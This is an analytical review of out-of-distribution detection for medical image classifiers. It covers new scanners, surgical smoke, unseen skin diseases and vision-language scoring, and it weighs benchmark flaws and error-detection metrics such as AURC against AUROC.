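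Relative Mahalanobis distance scored 52.1% on the new scanner, little better than guessing, while plain Mahalanobis distance scored 92.6%. The gap comes from subtracting the distance to a background Gaussian. Once the features are rescaled to equal variance within the classes, the background Gaussian differs from the class Gaussians only in directions that separate the class centres, so the subtraction cancels all other directions. With $C$ classes, at most $C-1$ directions remain. Relative distance therefore depends on one direction for the two-class brain classifier and two for the histology classifier. Far more remain with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which may be why relative distance does well there.

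These results support the suspicion that relative distance is a poor choice for unfamiliar scanners, but they don't clearly support the idea that it is better for unfamiliar tissue. On the two cancers from the training scanner, it was slightly better than plain distance for melanoma and clearly worse for neuroendocrine tumours.

Nearest-neighbour scoring detected scans from the new scanner (AUROC 97.6%) as well as it detected scans of patients with stroke (96.3%) or brain tumours (96.7%). The stroke and tumour scans came from other collections, and the stroke collection alone has 33 cohorts, so these scans differ from the training images in origin as well as disease. The tumour scans came with the skull already removed, while Gutbrod and colleagues removed it from the others using software they chose, and a detector could respond to traces of this processing. Since a change of scanner is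 enough to produce such a high AUROC, the similar figures for stroke and tumours are weak evidence that the detector responds to the disease.

A hospital may not need a neural network to recognise a new scanner. Gutbrod and colleagues used metadata to identify the scanner used for each brain scan, and hospital software could check that entry against a list of the scanners in the training set. An image-based detector is more useful when the metadata are missing, or when something such as a software update or a fault changes the images without changing the scanner's name. Unlike a model number, it also gives some indication of how different the images are.

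### An unseen operation in endoscopy

The covariate-shifted images in the endoscopy benchmark show surgical smoke, with no planned change of camera or hospital. On frames with medium smoke, the AUROC was 23.8% for the softmax score, 24.0% for nearest-neighbour scoring and 38.3% for Mahalanobis distance. Even the multi-layer ensemble reached only 45.7%. To catch 95% of the smoky frames, the ensemble would also have had to flag every frame without smoke.

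Gutbrod and colleagues attribute the failure to the smoke, which is subtle and has little effect on the classifier. That would explain an AUROC near 50%, but not one of 24%, which means the detector scores clean frames as more unfamiliar than smoky ones in about three out of four comparisons.

The detector ranked the clean test frames as more unfamiliar than the smoky ones, possibly because of how the videos were divided. Of the six available operations, four supplied the training frames and a fifth supplied all the clean test frames, which were meant to be familiar. The smoky test frames came from all five of these operations. Many smoky frames therefore show a patient, camera view and lighting that the network had trained on, while every clean test frame shows an operation that was not in the training set. A detector that responds more to the operation than to the smoke would produce this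 ranking.

Heavy smoke was easier for some scores, with 73.8% for Mahalanobis distance and 84.4% for the ensemble. Nearest-neighbour scoring stayed below 50%, at 44.1%.

If this explanation is right, a new patient from the same source can change an image's score more than a visible disturbance does. The choice of familiar test images can then matter as much as the choice of OOD images. A detector could have a much lower false alarm rate on held-out images from the training patients than on images from new patients.

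### Segmentation of CT and MRI scans

Many medical models perform segmentation, which means outlining a structure, such as a tumour, instead of naming a diagnosis. Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, tested detectors on three-dimensional scans with changes that occur in clinical practice. The best method not designed for segmentation had a mean FPR@95 of 0.59, and the best one designed for it had 0.31. Depending on which class counts as positive, the better of the two either wrongly flagged an average of 31% of familiar scans or accepted an average of 31% of OOD scans. The researchers concluded that none of the methods was acceptable. The study was not designed to compare contrastive training with other training, so it does not show whether contrastive training helps.

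More recently, *Random forest-based out-of-distribution detection for robust lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025) reported lower error rates on lung tumour scans with a detector trained on some unfamiliar scans. The detector, RF-Deep, passes features from the encoder of a segmentation network to a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on whether a scan is unfamiliar.

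The encoder first trained on 10,432 unlabelled CT scans by masked image modelling, in which the network fills in hidden parts of a scan. This is self-supervised, like instance discrimination, but it is not contrastive, because the loss never compares one scan with another. The network then learned from 317 labelled scans to outline lung cancers.

RF-Deep's FPR@95, apparently the share of familiar scans wrongly flagged, was 18.3% for scans of patients with pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), 27.7% for COVID-19 and below 1% for abdominal CT. The abdominal scans show the wrong part of the body, so simpler methods could probably have excluded them. The other two sets are harder to interpret. Radiologists usually look for a pulmonary embolism on scans taken just as injected dye fills the lung arteries, so these scans may differ from the training scans in protocol as well as disease.

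*Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar, 2025) describes a later version that takes its features from several regions around the predicted tumours. This makes sense for a safety check, since clinicians will act on the predicted tumour. Training the forest takes as few as 40 labelled scans, 20 familiar and 20 OOD. Rangnekar evaluated the method on 2,232 CT volumes, which again differed from the training scans mainly by disease and organ. They included scans of patients with pulmonary embolism, patients with kidney cancer, patients who had tested negative for COVID-19 and people with a healthy pancreas.

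Neither version provides direct evidence about a new scanner. But a hospital could collect 20 scans within days of installing one, and a forest trained on them might recognise that scanner's images well. It would not be guaranteed to detect any other change. The histology ensemble has the same limitation, because its weights also depend on the unfamiliar examples available to its developers.

### What contrastive training might change

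Gutbrod and colleagues' results support computing scores from features, as Winkens and colleagues did. However, they did not test contrastive training, because all three of their networks were trained with ordinary cross-entropy. A contrastive encoder could be better or worse at detecting images from a new scanner, probably depending on how many scanners contributed training images.

Instance discrimination trains an encoder to record whatever helps it pick out an image's other copy from the candidates in a batch. If all the training images come from one scanner, the candidates share the same colour response and kind of noise. These properties don't help identify the copy, so the loss doesn't directly train the encoder to record them or to separate that scanner's images from those of other scanners.

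When the training images come from several scanners, the network can lower its loss by recording which scanner produced each image, unless the augmentations disguise it. Suppose a batch of 4,096 images comes in equal parts from eight scanners. Guessing among all 8,191 candidates gives a loss of about 9.0. If the network can recognise the scanner, only 1,023 candidates remain, and the loss falls to about 6.9. SimCLR's random colour changes would hide much of the difference between stains, but they might leave sharpness and noise patterns intact.

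An encoder that distinguishes eight known scanners may still map images from a ninth close to images from those eight. Its features would contain information about scanners, but the new scanner's images would not look unusual.

On ImageNet, *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) compared three label-free scores across three self-supervised encoders and found larger differences between the encoders than between the scores. The best encoder was DINOv2, whose training builds on a method without negative pairs. This is a reason to test different kinds of training on medical images, but not a reason to favour contrastive training. Rangnekar, by contrast, found that RF-Deep performed consistently across encoders with different pretraining. The two findings may be compatible, because a forest trained on OOD examples can learn which features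 matter, while a detector without such examples depends on how the encoder arranges its features.

The choice of layer may matter as much as the training. Rai and colleagues found that early layers worked best on tissue slides in a medical model trained contrastively, so the advantage of early layers is not confined to cross-entropy networks. Comparing only final features could make both kinds of training look poor at detecting a new scanner, even if the change was detectable a few layers earlier in both networks.

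Comparing training methods takes more work than comparing post-hoc scores, because each contrastive method needs its own network. Gutbrod and colleagues could compute all 24 scores from the same network. To include CIDER in a comparison of detectors in *The Invisible Gorilla*, Anthony (2026) trained a separate model with the supervised contrastive loss.

The images for such a test are now easier to use, because *Source code for pytorch_ood.benchmark.img.openmibood* adds all three benchmarks to pytorch-ood, a general software library for OOD detection. Researchers who use it should check the set-up against the original. The library's documentation describes the endoscopy task as recognising the phase of surgery, while Gutbrod and colleagues' classifier identifies the instrument. Its example code for brain MRI loads only the central slice of each scan, whereas the original network processed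 the whole volume. Results from a single slice would not be comparable with the 92.6% and 97.6% above.

A fair test would train two networks of the same design on the same slides from the same starting weights, one with cross-entropy and one with a contrastive loss. It would compute the same scores at the same layers for both, and repeat the contrastive training without colour changes to measure what those changes remove. It would also record the classifier's accuracy on each new scanner. Without this accuracy, a higher AUROC could mean either that the detector catches more wrong diagnoses or that it flags more correct ones.

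## Diseases absent from the training data

A classifier can still return the correct diagnosis after a hospital changes scanners, but not when a patient has a disease it never learned. Roy and colleagues ran the most direct clinical test of this problem. Their group included Winkens and several others who had proposed contrastive training for OOD detection the year before.

The study used 14,427 teledermatology cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. It treated the 26 conditions with at least 100 cases as in-distribution and the other 199 as OOD. It divided the rare conditions among the training, validation and test sets, so that each appeared in only one set.

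| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cases (26 conditions) | 8,854 | 1,251 | 1,192 |
| Rare cases | 1,111 | 1,082 | 937 |
| Rare conditions | 68 | 66 | 65 |

No patient or rare condition appears in more than one set. A developer can train a detector on 68 rare conditions, but the test measures whether it flags 65 others. This is harder than in practice, where some rare cases would involve conditions the developer already had examples of. All the cases come from one collection, so a detector can't identify the unseen diseases from differences between collections, as it might in the brain MRI benchmark.

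### A class for every rare condition

Clinics often have a few cases of many rare diseases, which makes outlier exposure practical. The original form of outlier exposure trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the familiar classes when it receives a known OOD image. Another method, the reject bucket, adds a single class for all the known outliers, so that class has to cover 68 conditions that may look nothing alike.

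The hierarchical outlier detection (HOD) loss of Roy and colleagues gives each of the 68 conditions its own class, for 94 classes in all. The OOD score is the total probability of the rare ones:

$$s_{\text{HOD}}(x)=p(\text{out}\mid x)=\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{rare}}p(c\mid x)$$

Suppose a model gives a new case a 40% probability of eczema and a 20% probability of each of three rare conditions. Eczema is the most probable single diagnosis, but the OOD score is 60%, the sum of the rare conditions' probabilities. None of the three can be the right diagnosis in this test, because the test diseases are absent from the training data. Their probabilities are used only as a sign that the case resembles the rare conditions more than the familiar ones.

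Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$L=L_{\text{fine}}+\lambda L_{\text{coarse}}$$

The fine loss is ordinary cross-entropy over the 94 conditions. The coarse loss is the negative logarithm of the total probability assigned to the correct group, familiar or rare. Suppose the network assigns 30% to the correct condition in a training case of a rare condition. The fine loss is then 1.20, however the other 70% is distributed. If the 70% goes to other rare conditions, the coarse loss is zero. If it goes to familiar conditions, the coarse loss is also 1.20, and a $\lambda$ of 0.1 brings the total loss to 1.32. The coarse loss therefore rewards the network for classifying a case as rare even when it assigns the wrong rare condition.

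Roy and Ren (2022) found in *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* that too much weight on the coarse loss is harmful. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1 lowered the AUROC from 79.4% to 71.3%, and accuracy on familiar conditions from 74.0% to 50.5%. They also tried separating familiar from rare cases before naming the condition, but this worked less well, perhaps because the first step created a bottleneck.

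### The gain from known outliers

To compare these methods, Roy and colleagues started every network from BiT-L, an encoder trained with labels on JFT, a natural-image dataset much larger than ImageNet. All figures are percentages. Roy and colleagues don't say which class is positive for FPR@95.

| Training and score | AUROC | FPR@95 | Accuracy on familiar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known outliers, Mahalanobis | 68.1 | 90.4 | 69.1 |
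| No known outliers, softmax probability | 72.1 | 81.3 | 69.1 |
| Outlier exposure, softmax probability | 72.9 | 81.0 | 68.2 |
| Reject bucket | 75.6 | 72.3 | 72.8 |
| One class per rare condition, no coarse loss | 78.3 | 72.9 | 75.6 |
| Full HOD loss | 79.4 | 65.9 | 74.0 |

Training with the 1,111 known outlier cases raised the AUROC by up to 7.3 points over the softmax score, depending on how the network used them. Outlier exposure in its original form added less than a point. The reject bucket added 3.5 points, separate classes added another 2.7, and the coarse loss added the last 1.1.

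The AUROC also rose with the number of rare conditions used as known outliers in training, from 73.1% with 17 conditions to 77.4% with 34 and 78.7% with 51. Going from 51 to 68 added only 0.7 points, which is less than the variation between runs. Roy and colleagues nonetheless see no plateau and expect further rare conditions to help.

Even the results without known outliers benefited somewhat from rare cases, because the group chose the best checkpoint for every method by its AUROC on the validation set, which contains 66 rare conditions.

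### The gain from contrastive pretraining

The same study tried four starting points for the encoder. The two contrastive ones, SimCLR and MICLe, began with ImageNet weights and then trained on unlabelled skin photographs. These were the training images and 271,433 others, mostly from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. MICLe also matches different photographs from the same case.

| Starting point | AUROC, reject bucket | AUROC, HOD loss | Accuracy, HOD loss |
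|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.7 | 77.0 | 69.7 |
| SimCLR | 75.2 | 77.2 | 69.0 |
| MICLe | 76.7 | 78.8 | 70.7 |
| BiT-L | 75.6 | 79.4 | 74.0 |

SimCLR started from ImageNet weights, so the difference between the first two rows estimates what the contrastive stage added. It was 0.5 points with the reject bucket and 0.2 with the HOD loss, both within the variation between runs. MICLe added about 2 points with either method. Roy and colleagues suggest that matching photographs from the same case taught the encoder features of the whole case, which is what the detector has to flag.

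With the HOD loss, BiT-L did slightly better than MICLe, although its pretraining included no unlabelled skin images. BiT-L also uses a different kind of normalisation, so the larger image collection may not fully explain its advantage. The gap was only 0.6 points, and the standard deviation across five runs was 1.0 for BiT-L and 0.6 for MICLe. Each model's five runs used the same pretrained encoder and differed only in the new final layers and the order of the cases. Repeating the pretraining would probably have increased the variation.

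In this study, training with known outliers added about 7 points, and contrastive pretraining added between zero and 2. The gains are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from BiT-L networks and the second from networks already trained with known outliers. The study reports no contrastive network trained without known outliers, so it can't show whether contrastive pretraining would help a hospital that has none.

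The experiment also tests a weaker form of the original proposal. Winkens and colleagues kept the contrastive loss during the supervised stage, but this experiment used it only to set the starting weights. Later training on 94 labels could have removed whatever the contrastive stage had preserved. The set-up favours contrastive training in one respect, because the Australian and New Zealand images were unlabelled and some may show conditions that the test treats as unseen.

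Combining encoders gave the best result. The group searched all 40 trained networks for the set of five that did best on the validation data. The best set had three BiT-L and two MICLe networks, all with the HOD loss, and reached an AUROC of 83.0% and an FPR@95 of 61.4%. Five BiT-L networks with the HOD loss had an AUROC of 81.6%, and five MICLe networks 80.5%. Networks with contrastive pretraining disagreed more with those pretrained only on natural images than with one another, so the mixture probably cancelled more errors. The AUROC gain of 1.4 points over BiT-L alone is modest, but it suggests that contrastive pretraining added something that the larger image collection didn't.

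### Why Mahalanobis distance did worse

On the skin cases, the Mahalanobis distance that Winkens and colleagues had favoured scored 4 points lower than the softmax probability. When the network had a reject class, the distance reached a validation AUROC of 70%, compared with 77% for the probability of that class.

Roy and colleagues blame the small classes. The 26 familiar conditions averaged about 340 training cases each, and the rarest had roughly 80. Estimating a separate covariance matrix for each condition would need 513 cases per condition.

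The shortage of cases may be only part of the explanation, because the unseen conditions are also near-OOD. Plain Mahalanobis distance often does badly on near-OOD images even when the classes are large.

### Risk groups and skin types

Dermatologists sorted the 65 unseen conditions by their worst possible outcome without treatment. High-risk conditions are those that could cause permanent impairment or death, including some that rarely kill, such as urticaria (hives). The table compares the mixed ensemble with a baseline of five ImageNet networks that used a reject bucket. Skin types follow the Fitzpatrick scale, from 1 (palest) to 6 (darkest).

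| Group | Unseen cases | Baseline AUROC | Mixed ensemble AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 64 | 81.6 | 89.2 |
| Medium risk | 296 | 77.9 | 81.4 |
| Low risk | 577 | 75.1 | 83.3 |
| Skin types 1 and 2 | 127 | 75.1 | 82.9 |
| Skin type 3 | 249 | 78.2 | 84.3 |
| Skin type 4 | 215 | 77.1 | 84.8 |
| Skin types 5 and 6 | 18 | 77.3 | 94.3 |

The most dangerous conditions were the easiest to detect, which is reassuring. The 94.3% AUROC for the darkest skin is much less certain, because it is based on only 18 cases of unseen diseases and 28 of familiar ones. Moving one of those 18 from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 5.6 points. Roy and colleagues warn against drawing confident conclusions from this group. The ensembles also differ in pretraining and loss, so none of these gains can be attributed to contrastive training alone.

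### What the cost matrix rewards

AUROC ignores whether the diagnosis is right, so the study also gave each outcome a cost:

| | System gives a diagnosis | System abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar condition | 0 if right, 1 if wrong | 0.5 |
| Rare condition | 1 | 0 |

The mixed ensemble cost less than the baseline at every threshold. Its cost was lowest when it caught 92% of the rare cases.

The 92% target depends heavily on the share of cases that are rare conditions. In the test set, that share is 44%. Abstaining on every case there would give an average penalty of 0.28 per case, while diagnosing every case would give 0.57, given the ensemble's 76.3% accuracy on familiar conditions. In the original collection, only about a fifth of cases were rare, and the penalties would be 0.40 for abstaining and 0.39 for diagnosing. A clinic that adopted the target would therefore probably abstain too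 often.

The matrix also assigns the same penalty to every wrong diagnosis, so mistaking one harmless rash for another is penalized as heavily as missing a condition that could kill the patient.

### Everyday photographs as known outliers

A hospital without images of rare diseases could use other images as its known outliers. *MARVEL* (Anudeep and Sundaresan, 2026) used photographs from 100 ImageNet categories and tested the resulting detectors on retinal photographs, skin lesions and colon tissue, with some classes withheld from training.

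MARVEL's training sets are deliberately unbalanced, with 50 times as many images in the largest class as in the smallest. Detectors easily confuse rare familiar diseases with unseen ones, so MARVEL combines three classifiers that favour the rare classes to different degrees. In the classifier with the intermediate degree, the logit for a case from the smallest class must exceed the largest class's logit by an extra log 50, or about 3.9, to get the same loss as without the adjustment. A separate classifier learns to distinguish medical images from photographs. The OOD score averages this classifier's output with the probability that the other three assign to an extra "outlier" class.

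The table gives AUROC in percent. PASCL, an earlier method, applies a supervised contrastive loss to the rare classes and the known outliers.

| Method and test images | Retina | Skin | Colon tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure, withheld classes | 53.6 | 44.8 | 61.0 |
| PASCL, withheld classes | 54.8 | 44.7 | 53.6 |
| MARVEL, withheld classes | 59.9 | 54.0 | 69.2 |
| MARVEL, everyday photographs | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

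MARVEL separated medical images from new photographs almost perfectly, but on withheld retinal and skin diseases it was little better than guessing. It accepted 91.2% of the withheld retinal images at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. Training a network to tell retinal images from photographs evidently teaches it little about the differences between retinal diseases. The higher figure for colon tissue doesn't concern diseases, because the withheld classes are background, debris and normal mucosa.

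Every method in the comparison trained on the photographs, so the comparison can't show whether the photographs helped with unseen diseases. For the skin test, the paper also lists melanoma as both a familiar and a withheld class. This may be a misprint, but if it isn't, part of the test was impossible to pass.

### Comparing an image with disease names

Image-text models such as CLIP offer a way to detect unseen diseases without training a classifier. A developer writes down the familiar diagnoses, and maximum concept matching (MCM) scores an image by how clearly one of them matches best. With $v$ for the image's features and $t_c$ for those of each name, the score is

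$$s_{\text{MCM}}(x)=1-\max_c\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(v,t_c)/\tau)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(v,t_{c'})/\tau)}$$

Suppose a retinal photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to "diabetic retinopathy" and 0.20 to "normal retina". Softmax with a temperature of 0.05 then gives diabetic retinopathy a probability of 88%. A photograph of a dog might have similarities of 0.05 and −0.05. It resembles both descriptions far less, but the probability is again 88% because softmax, as in an ordinary classifier, depends only on the difference between the similarities and ignores their overall level.

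At MICCAI 2025, a conference on medical imaging, Ju, Zhou and colleagues, in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, presented a benchmark for such scores. Each test has two familiar classes:

- Retinal photographs are normal or show diabetic retinopathy. The unseen diseases are glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration, and the covariate shift is a wider field of view.
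- Chest X-rays are normal or show pneumonia. The unseen disease is COVID-19 pneumonia, and the covariate shift is CT.
- Lung tissue is benign or shows adenocarcinoma. The unseen disease is squamous cell carcinoma, and the covariate shift is colon tissue.

They also proposed hierarchical prompts, which replace the bare disease name with descriptions at several levels of detail. A language model writes these descriptions, which include the organ, the type of image and signs such as "microaneurysms". The table gives AUROC in percent for the model that best recognised the familiar classes in each field. The "fine-tuned" rows add LoCoOp, which adjusts the prompts using 50 images per familiar class.

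| Model and prompts | Unseen disease | Covariate shift | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR (retina), names | 53.9 | 42.4 | 76.4 |
| FLAIR, hierarchical | 66.7 | 87.7 | 82.4 |
| FLAIR, hierarchical, fine-tuned | 74.1 | 62.4 | 88.3 |
| UniMedCLIP (X-ray), names | 53.7 | 75.9 | 62.9 |
| UniMedCLIP, hierarchical | 71.1 | 82.5 | 35.1 |
| UniMedCLIP, hierarchical, fine-tuned | 77.9 | 82.9 | 44.2 |
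| QuiltNet (tissue), names | 55.9 | 39.8 | 51.9 |
| QuiltNet, hierarchical | 63.0 | 37.5 | 59.3 |
| QuiltNet, hierarchical, fine-tuned | 69.5 | 49.9 | 66.7 |

When the prompts contained only names, all three models performed close to chance on unseen diseases. Detailed prompts raised the AUROC by 7 to 17 points, and fine-tuning added another 6 or 7. But the detailed prompts made UniMedCLIP worse than chance on everyday photographs. Ju and colleagues found that some models assign nearly all such photographs to a single class with high confidence. The three models used 5, 10 and 3 prompt levels, and if the group chose these numbers using the test images, the gains are overstated.

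The X-ray test also has a labeling problem, because COVID-19 pneumonia is a kind of pneumonia. A model that confidently matches it to the word "pneumonia" has classified the image correctly, yet the benchmark counts this as a failure. More generally, "unseen" here means only that the disease is missing from the list of names. A large training set of retinal images probably includes glaucoma, and a developer could add that disease to the list. The benchmark is weaker evidence of how a model handles a disease that nobody thought to name.

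Rai and colleagues later tested hierarchical prompts on tissue slides and brain MRI with two models. The prompts worsened near-OOD detection in all four combinations of image type and model, in one case from 55.2% to 25.3%, but improved far-OOD detection in three. The near-OOD sets contain changes of scanner and imaging technique as well as new cancers, so these results don't directly contradict the gains on unseen diseases. They do suggest that the benefit of detailed prompts is unreliable.

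### Looking for small lesions

The score above uses one set of features for the whole image, but a disease may change only a small part of it. In *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lai, Lu and colleagues (2025) therefore trained CLIP on the whole image, its four quarters and 16 smaller patches. They added the features of each larger region to those of the patches inside it, so that each patch kept some context.

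The group also makes artificial outliers from the familiar images. Earlier methods used background regions, which the group considers too easy to tell from a lesion, so it looks for patches at the lesion's edge instead. It finds them using entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the diseases. For example, with two diseases, a quarter of an image might get 90% for one disease, for an entropy of 0.33, while a patch inside that quarter gets 50% for each, for an entropy of 0.69. The lesion is then probably in the quarter but outside the patch. The group trains the model to keep the probabilities even on such patches.

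The method had an AUROC of 73.3% on Skin40, which has 40 familiar skin conditions and 158 unseen ones, and 85.8% on a set with four familiar and four unseen kinds of skin lesion. On colon tissue, with three classes withheld at a time, it reached 91.0%. Its average over the three sets was 2.3 points above that of the best competing method. At the usual threshold, it still classified 74.5% of the unseen conditions in Skin40 as familiar.

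The choice of artificial outliers made some difference. With all other components included, edge patches gave an AUROC of 73.3% on Skin40 and background patches gave 71.4%. Without the features from larger regions, background patches lowered the AUROC from 70.3% to 65.8%.

*Global and Local Vision-Language Alignment ...*, by Yan, Guan and colleagues in the same laboratory, does use background regions, in a supervised contrastive loss. The method needs only 8 or 16 labelled images per disease. For each image, it selects the 50 regions that best match written descriptions of the disease and the 50 that match them least. The best-matching regions form one class per disease, and the worst-matching regions from all images form one additional class. The loss pulls regions of the same class together and pushes regions of different classes apart.

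On Skin40, with 16 images per disease, the full method reached an AUROC of 71.1%, close to Lai and colleagues' result with the whole training set. But the contrastive loss seems to contribute little to that score. When Yan and colleagues added the components one at a time, the contrastive loss raised the AUROC from 67.2% to 67.5%, while comparing individual regions with individual descriptions raised it to 71.1%. The order in which they added the components may affect these gains, since removing any one component from the full method lowered the AUROC, in one case to 63.6%.

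### Newer scores for image-text models

Two methods from 2026 try to recover what the softmax step discards. Das, Wasalathilaka and colleagues (2026), in *PROTON*, add a distance to typical images. As a hospital's images arrive, the system stores the features of those that the model classifies with at least 70% probability, up to 100 per class. The average for each class, scaled to length 1, becomes its prototype $\mu_c$. The score is

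$$s(x)=\alpha\,s_{\text{MCM}}(x)+(1-\alpha)\left(1-\max_c v^{\top}\mu_c\right)$$

where $v$ also has length 1. The weight $\alpha$ stays between 0.3 and 0.7, and falls when the MCM scores of recent images vary widely.

On the retinal benchmark, this raised the AUROC from 53.9% to 62.7% for unseen diseases and from 42.4% to 66.3% for the wider field of view. Hierarchical prompts did better on both, but PROTON needs no written descriptions. However, if PROTON confidently misclassifies an image of an unseen disease, that image joins the stored images and can make later cases of the same disease look familiar. These results are for a setting where 70% of arriving images are familiar. When only 10% were, the AUROC for unseen diseases fell to 55.1%.

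The two parts of the score also give some indication of why an image was flagged. An image that matches a disease name with high confidence but lies far from the prototypes probably has a covariate shift. Das and colleagues used both parts to sort images into covariate shift, unseen disease and far-OOD, with an average F1 of 0.70.

The newest comparison, from November 2026, shows that detection of unseen diseases still lags behind. *CLASP* (Islam, Panambur and colleagues, 2026) keeps an image's similarity to every prompt at several layers, instead of only the highest similarity. It combines these similarities with 32 numbers that summarise the image features, fits one Gaussian to familiar images and scores each image by its Mahalanobis distance from that Gaussian.

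With UniMedCLIP, CLASP separated healthy brain scans from scans with gliomas at 99.97%. However, the two groups came from different collections, so CLASP may have detected differences between the collections rather than the tumours. The chest X-ray test is more informative. Its familiar images show normal lungs or pneumonia, and its unseen diseases are other findings from an overlapping collection, so Islam and colleagues had to remove duplicates. With eight prompts, the AUROC was 99.9% for children's X-rays, which are a covariate shift, and 65.4% for the unseen findings.

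The text did not improve that last figure, since the 32 image features alone reached 66.5%. Islam and colleagues' full method would have to flag 87.8% of the familiar X-rays too in order to catch 95% of the unseen findings.

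## When a flag should change the decision

Most detectors of unseen diseases also flag many familiar cases. An OOD score estimates whether an image is unfamiliar, but a clinician deciding whether to act on a flag mainly needs to know whether the model's answer is wrong.

| | The diagnosis is right | The diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | A typical case of eczema, labelled eczema | A faint pneumonia on an ordinary chest X-ray, labelled normal |
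| Unfamiliar image | A brain scan from a new scanner, correctly labelled Alzheimer's disease | A skin disease absent from the training data, labelled eczema |

A perfect OOD detector would flag both cases in the bottom row, while a perfect error detector would flag both in the right-hand column. The two would differ on the missed pneumonia and the correctly read brain scan.

An OOD detector is more useful when more of the classifier's errors come from unseen conditions. The best group of skin networks named the right condition in 76.3% of familiar cases. If a clinic's classifier had the same accuracy and 200 of its 1,000 cases involved unseen conditions, it would get all 200 wrong, along with about 190 of the 800 familiar cases. A perfect OOD detector would catch the 200 unseen cases, about half of the errors. If only 20 of the 1,000 cases were unseen, it would catch 20 of about 252 errors,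 or 8%.

### What a flag is worth

Real detectors also raise false flags, and when OOD images are rare, the false flags can greatly outnumber the true ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 images are OOD, and a detector flags 95% of them and 61% of the familiar images, which is roughly the FPR@95 of the best skin ensemble. It raises 19 true flags and about 598 false ones, so only 3% of its flags are correct. If it flagged 5% of the familiar images instead, it would raise 49 false flags, and 28% of its flags would be correct.

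In general, if $\pi$ is the share of images that are OOD, $t$ the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ the share of familiar images that it flags, then

$$P(\text{OOD}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

AUROC and FPR@95 do not depend on $\pi$, so neither reveals this problem. On a benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and OOD images, about six in ten of the first detector's flags would be right. When 2% of images are OOD, at least half of the flags would be right only if the detector flagged no more than about 1.9% of familiar images.

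A false flag can still be useful if it falls on a familiar image that the classifier got wrong. The next table assumes that the classifier is right on 76.3% of familiar images and that false flags are equally likely to fall on right and wrong diagnoses.

| Familiar images flagged | Total flags | Flagged diagnoses that are wrong | Unflagged diagnoses that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 617 | 26% | 24% |
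| 5% | 68 | 45% | 24% |

With the first detector, a flagged diagnosis is hardly more likely to be wrong than an unflagged one. Suppose a clinician's review always corrects a wrong diagnosis, and the burden of a review is a fixed fraction of the harm from a wrong diagnosis. Reviewing a case is then worthwhile if the chance of error exceeds that fraction. At 10%, the clinic should review every case, flagged or not, and at 50% it should review none. The first detector's flags change the decision only if the fraction is between 24% and 26%, and the second detector's only if it is between 24% and 45%.

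This calculation, like the cost matrix in the skin study, treats all errors as equally harmful. If missing an unseen disease does far more harm than confusing two familiar rashes, a flag can justify a review even when most flags are false alarms.

### Judging detectors by the errors they catch

A detector would be more useful if the familiar images it flagged were mostly ones the classifier had misdiagnosed, but the standard OOD test does not reward this. It counts a flag on a misdiagnosed familiar image as a false alarm, and it penalises a detector for accepting an unfamiliar image that the classifier diagnosed correctly. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues object in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) that this contradicts the stated purpose of much OOD research, which is to prevent a classifier from failing silently. They cite the paper by Winkens and colleagues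 as one example.

One proposal is to judge detectors by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. AURC averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Suppose a classifier gets one of five cases wrong, and the system answers the cases in order from most to least trustworthy. If the detector ranks the wrong case as the least trustworthy, the risk is zero until the system answers all five, when it rises to 20%. The average over the five levels is 4%. If the detector ranks the wrong case as the most trustworthy, the average is 46%.

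Jaeger and colleagues tested confidence scores on everyday photographs, camera-trap pictures of animals and lymph node slides. On slides from a new hospital, the accuracy of an ordinary convolutional network fell from 94.0% to 73.9%. A detector that flagged every slide from that hospital would have correctly identified them as coming from a new source, but the network would have classified nearly three quarters of the flagged slides correctly.

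No method beat the softmax probability across all the kinds of shift. With a vision transformer on the new hospital's slides, the softmax score had an AURC of 6.3% and Mahalanobis distance had 9.5%. The order reversed when CIFAR-10 images served as unseen classes for a CIFAR-100 classifier, with softmax at 23.8% and Mahalanobis distance at 21.9%. The team tuned the transformer separately for each score, so some of these differences may come from the classifiers rather than the scores.

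Results on medical images were similar. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores for detecting errors on familiar kinds of image, using six datasets that included chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs. No score consistently beat the softmax probability. One of the nine, which used distances from class centres, had improved OOD detection in earlier work but did not reliably improve error detection. Such errors are common in some tasks; the basic classifier for kidney cells was right only 66.3% of the time.

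The two groups disagree about how to measure success. Bernhardt and colleagues avoid risk-coverage curves because a more accurate classifier gets a better curve even if its confidence score is no better at finding errors. They instead use the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. Jaeger and colleagues reply, in effect, that AUROC can reward a method that makes the classifier worse, if the additional errors are easy to detect. Both concerns are reasonable. AUROC suits a comparison of scores on one fixed classifier. A hospital choosing between complete systems is better served by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), because errors by both the classifier and the confidence score will affect it.

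The case for judging detectors by whether they catch errors is weaker for unseen diseases. A classifier misdiagnoses every image of a disease it wasn't trained on, so detecting these images is the same task as detecting errors. Jaeger and colleagues therefore count every image of a new class as a failure. When they test on new classes, they also exclude misclassified images of familiar classes, so that a detector is neither rewarded nor penalised for flagging them.

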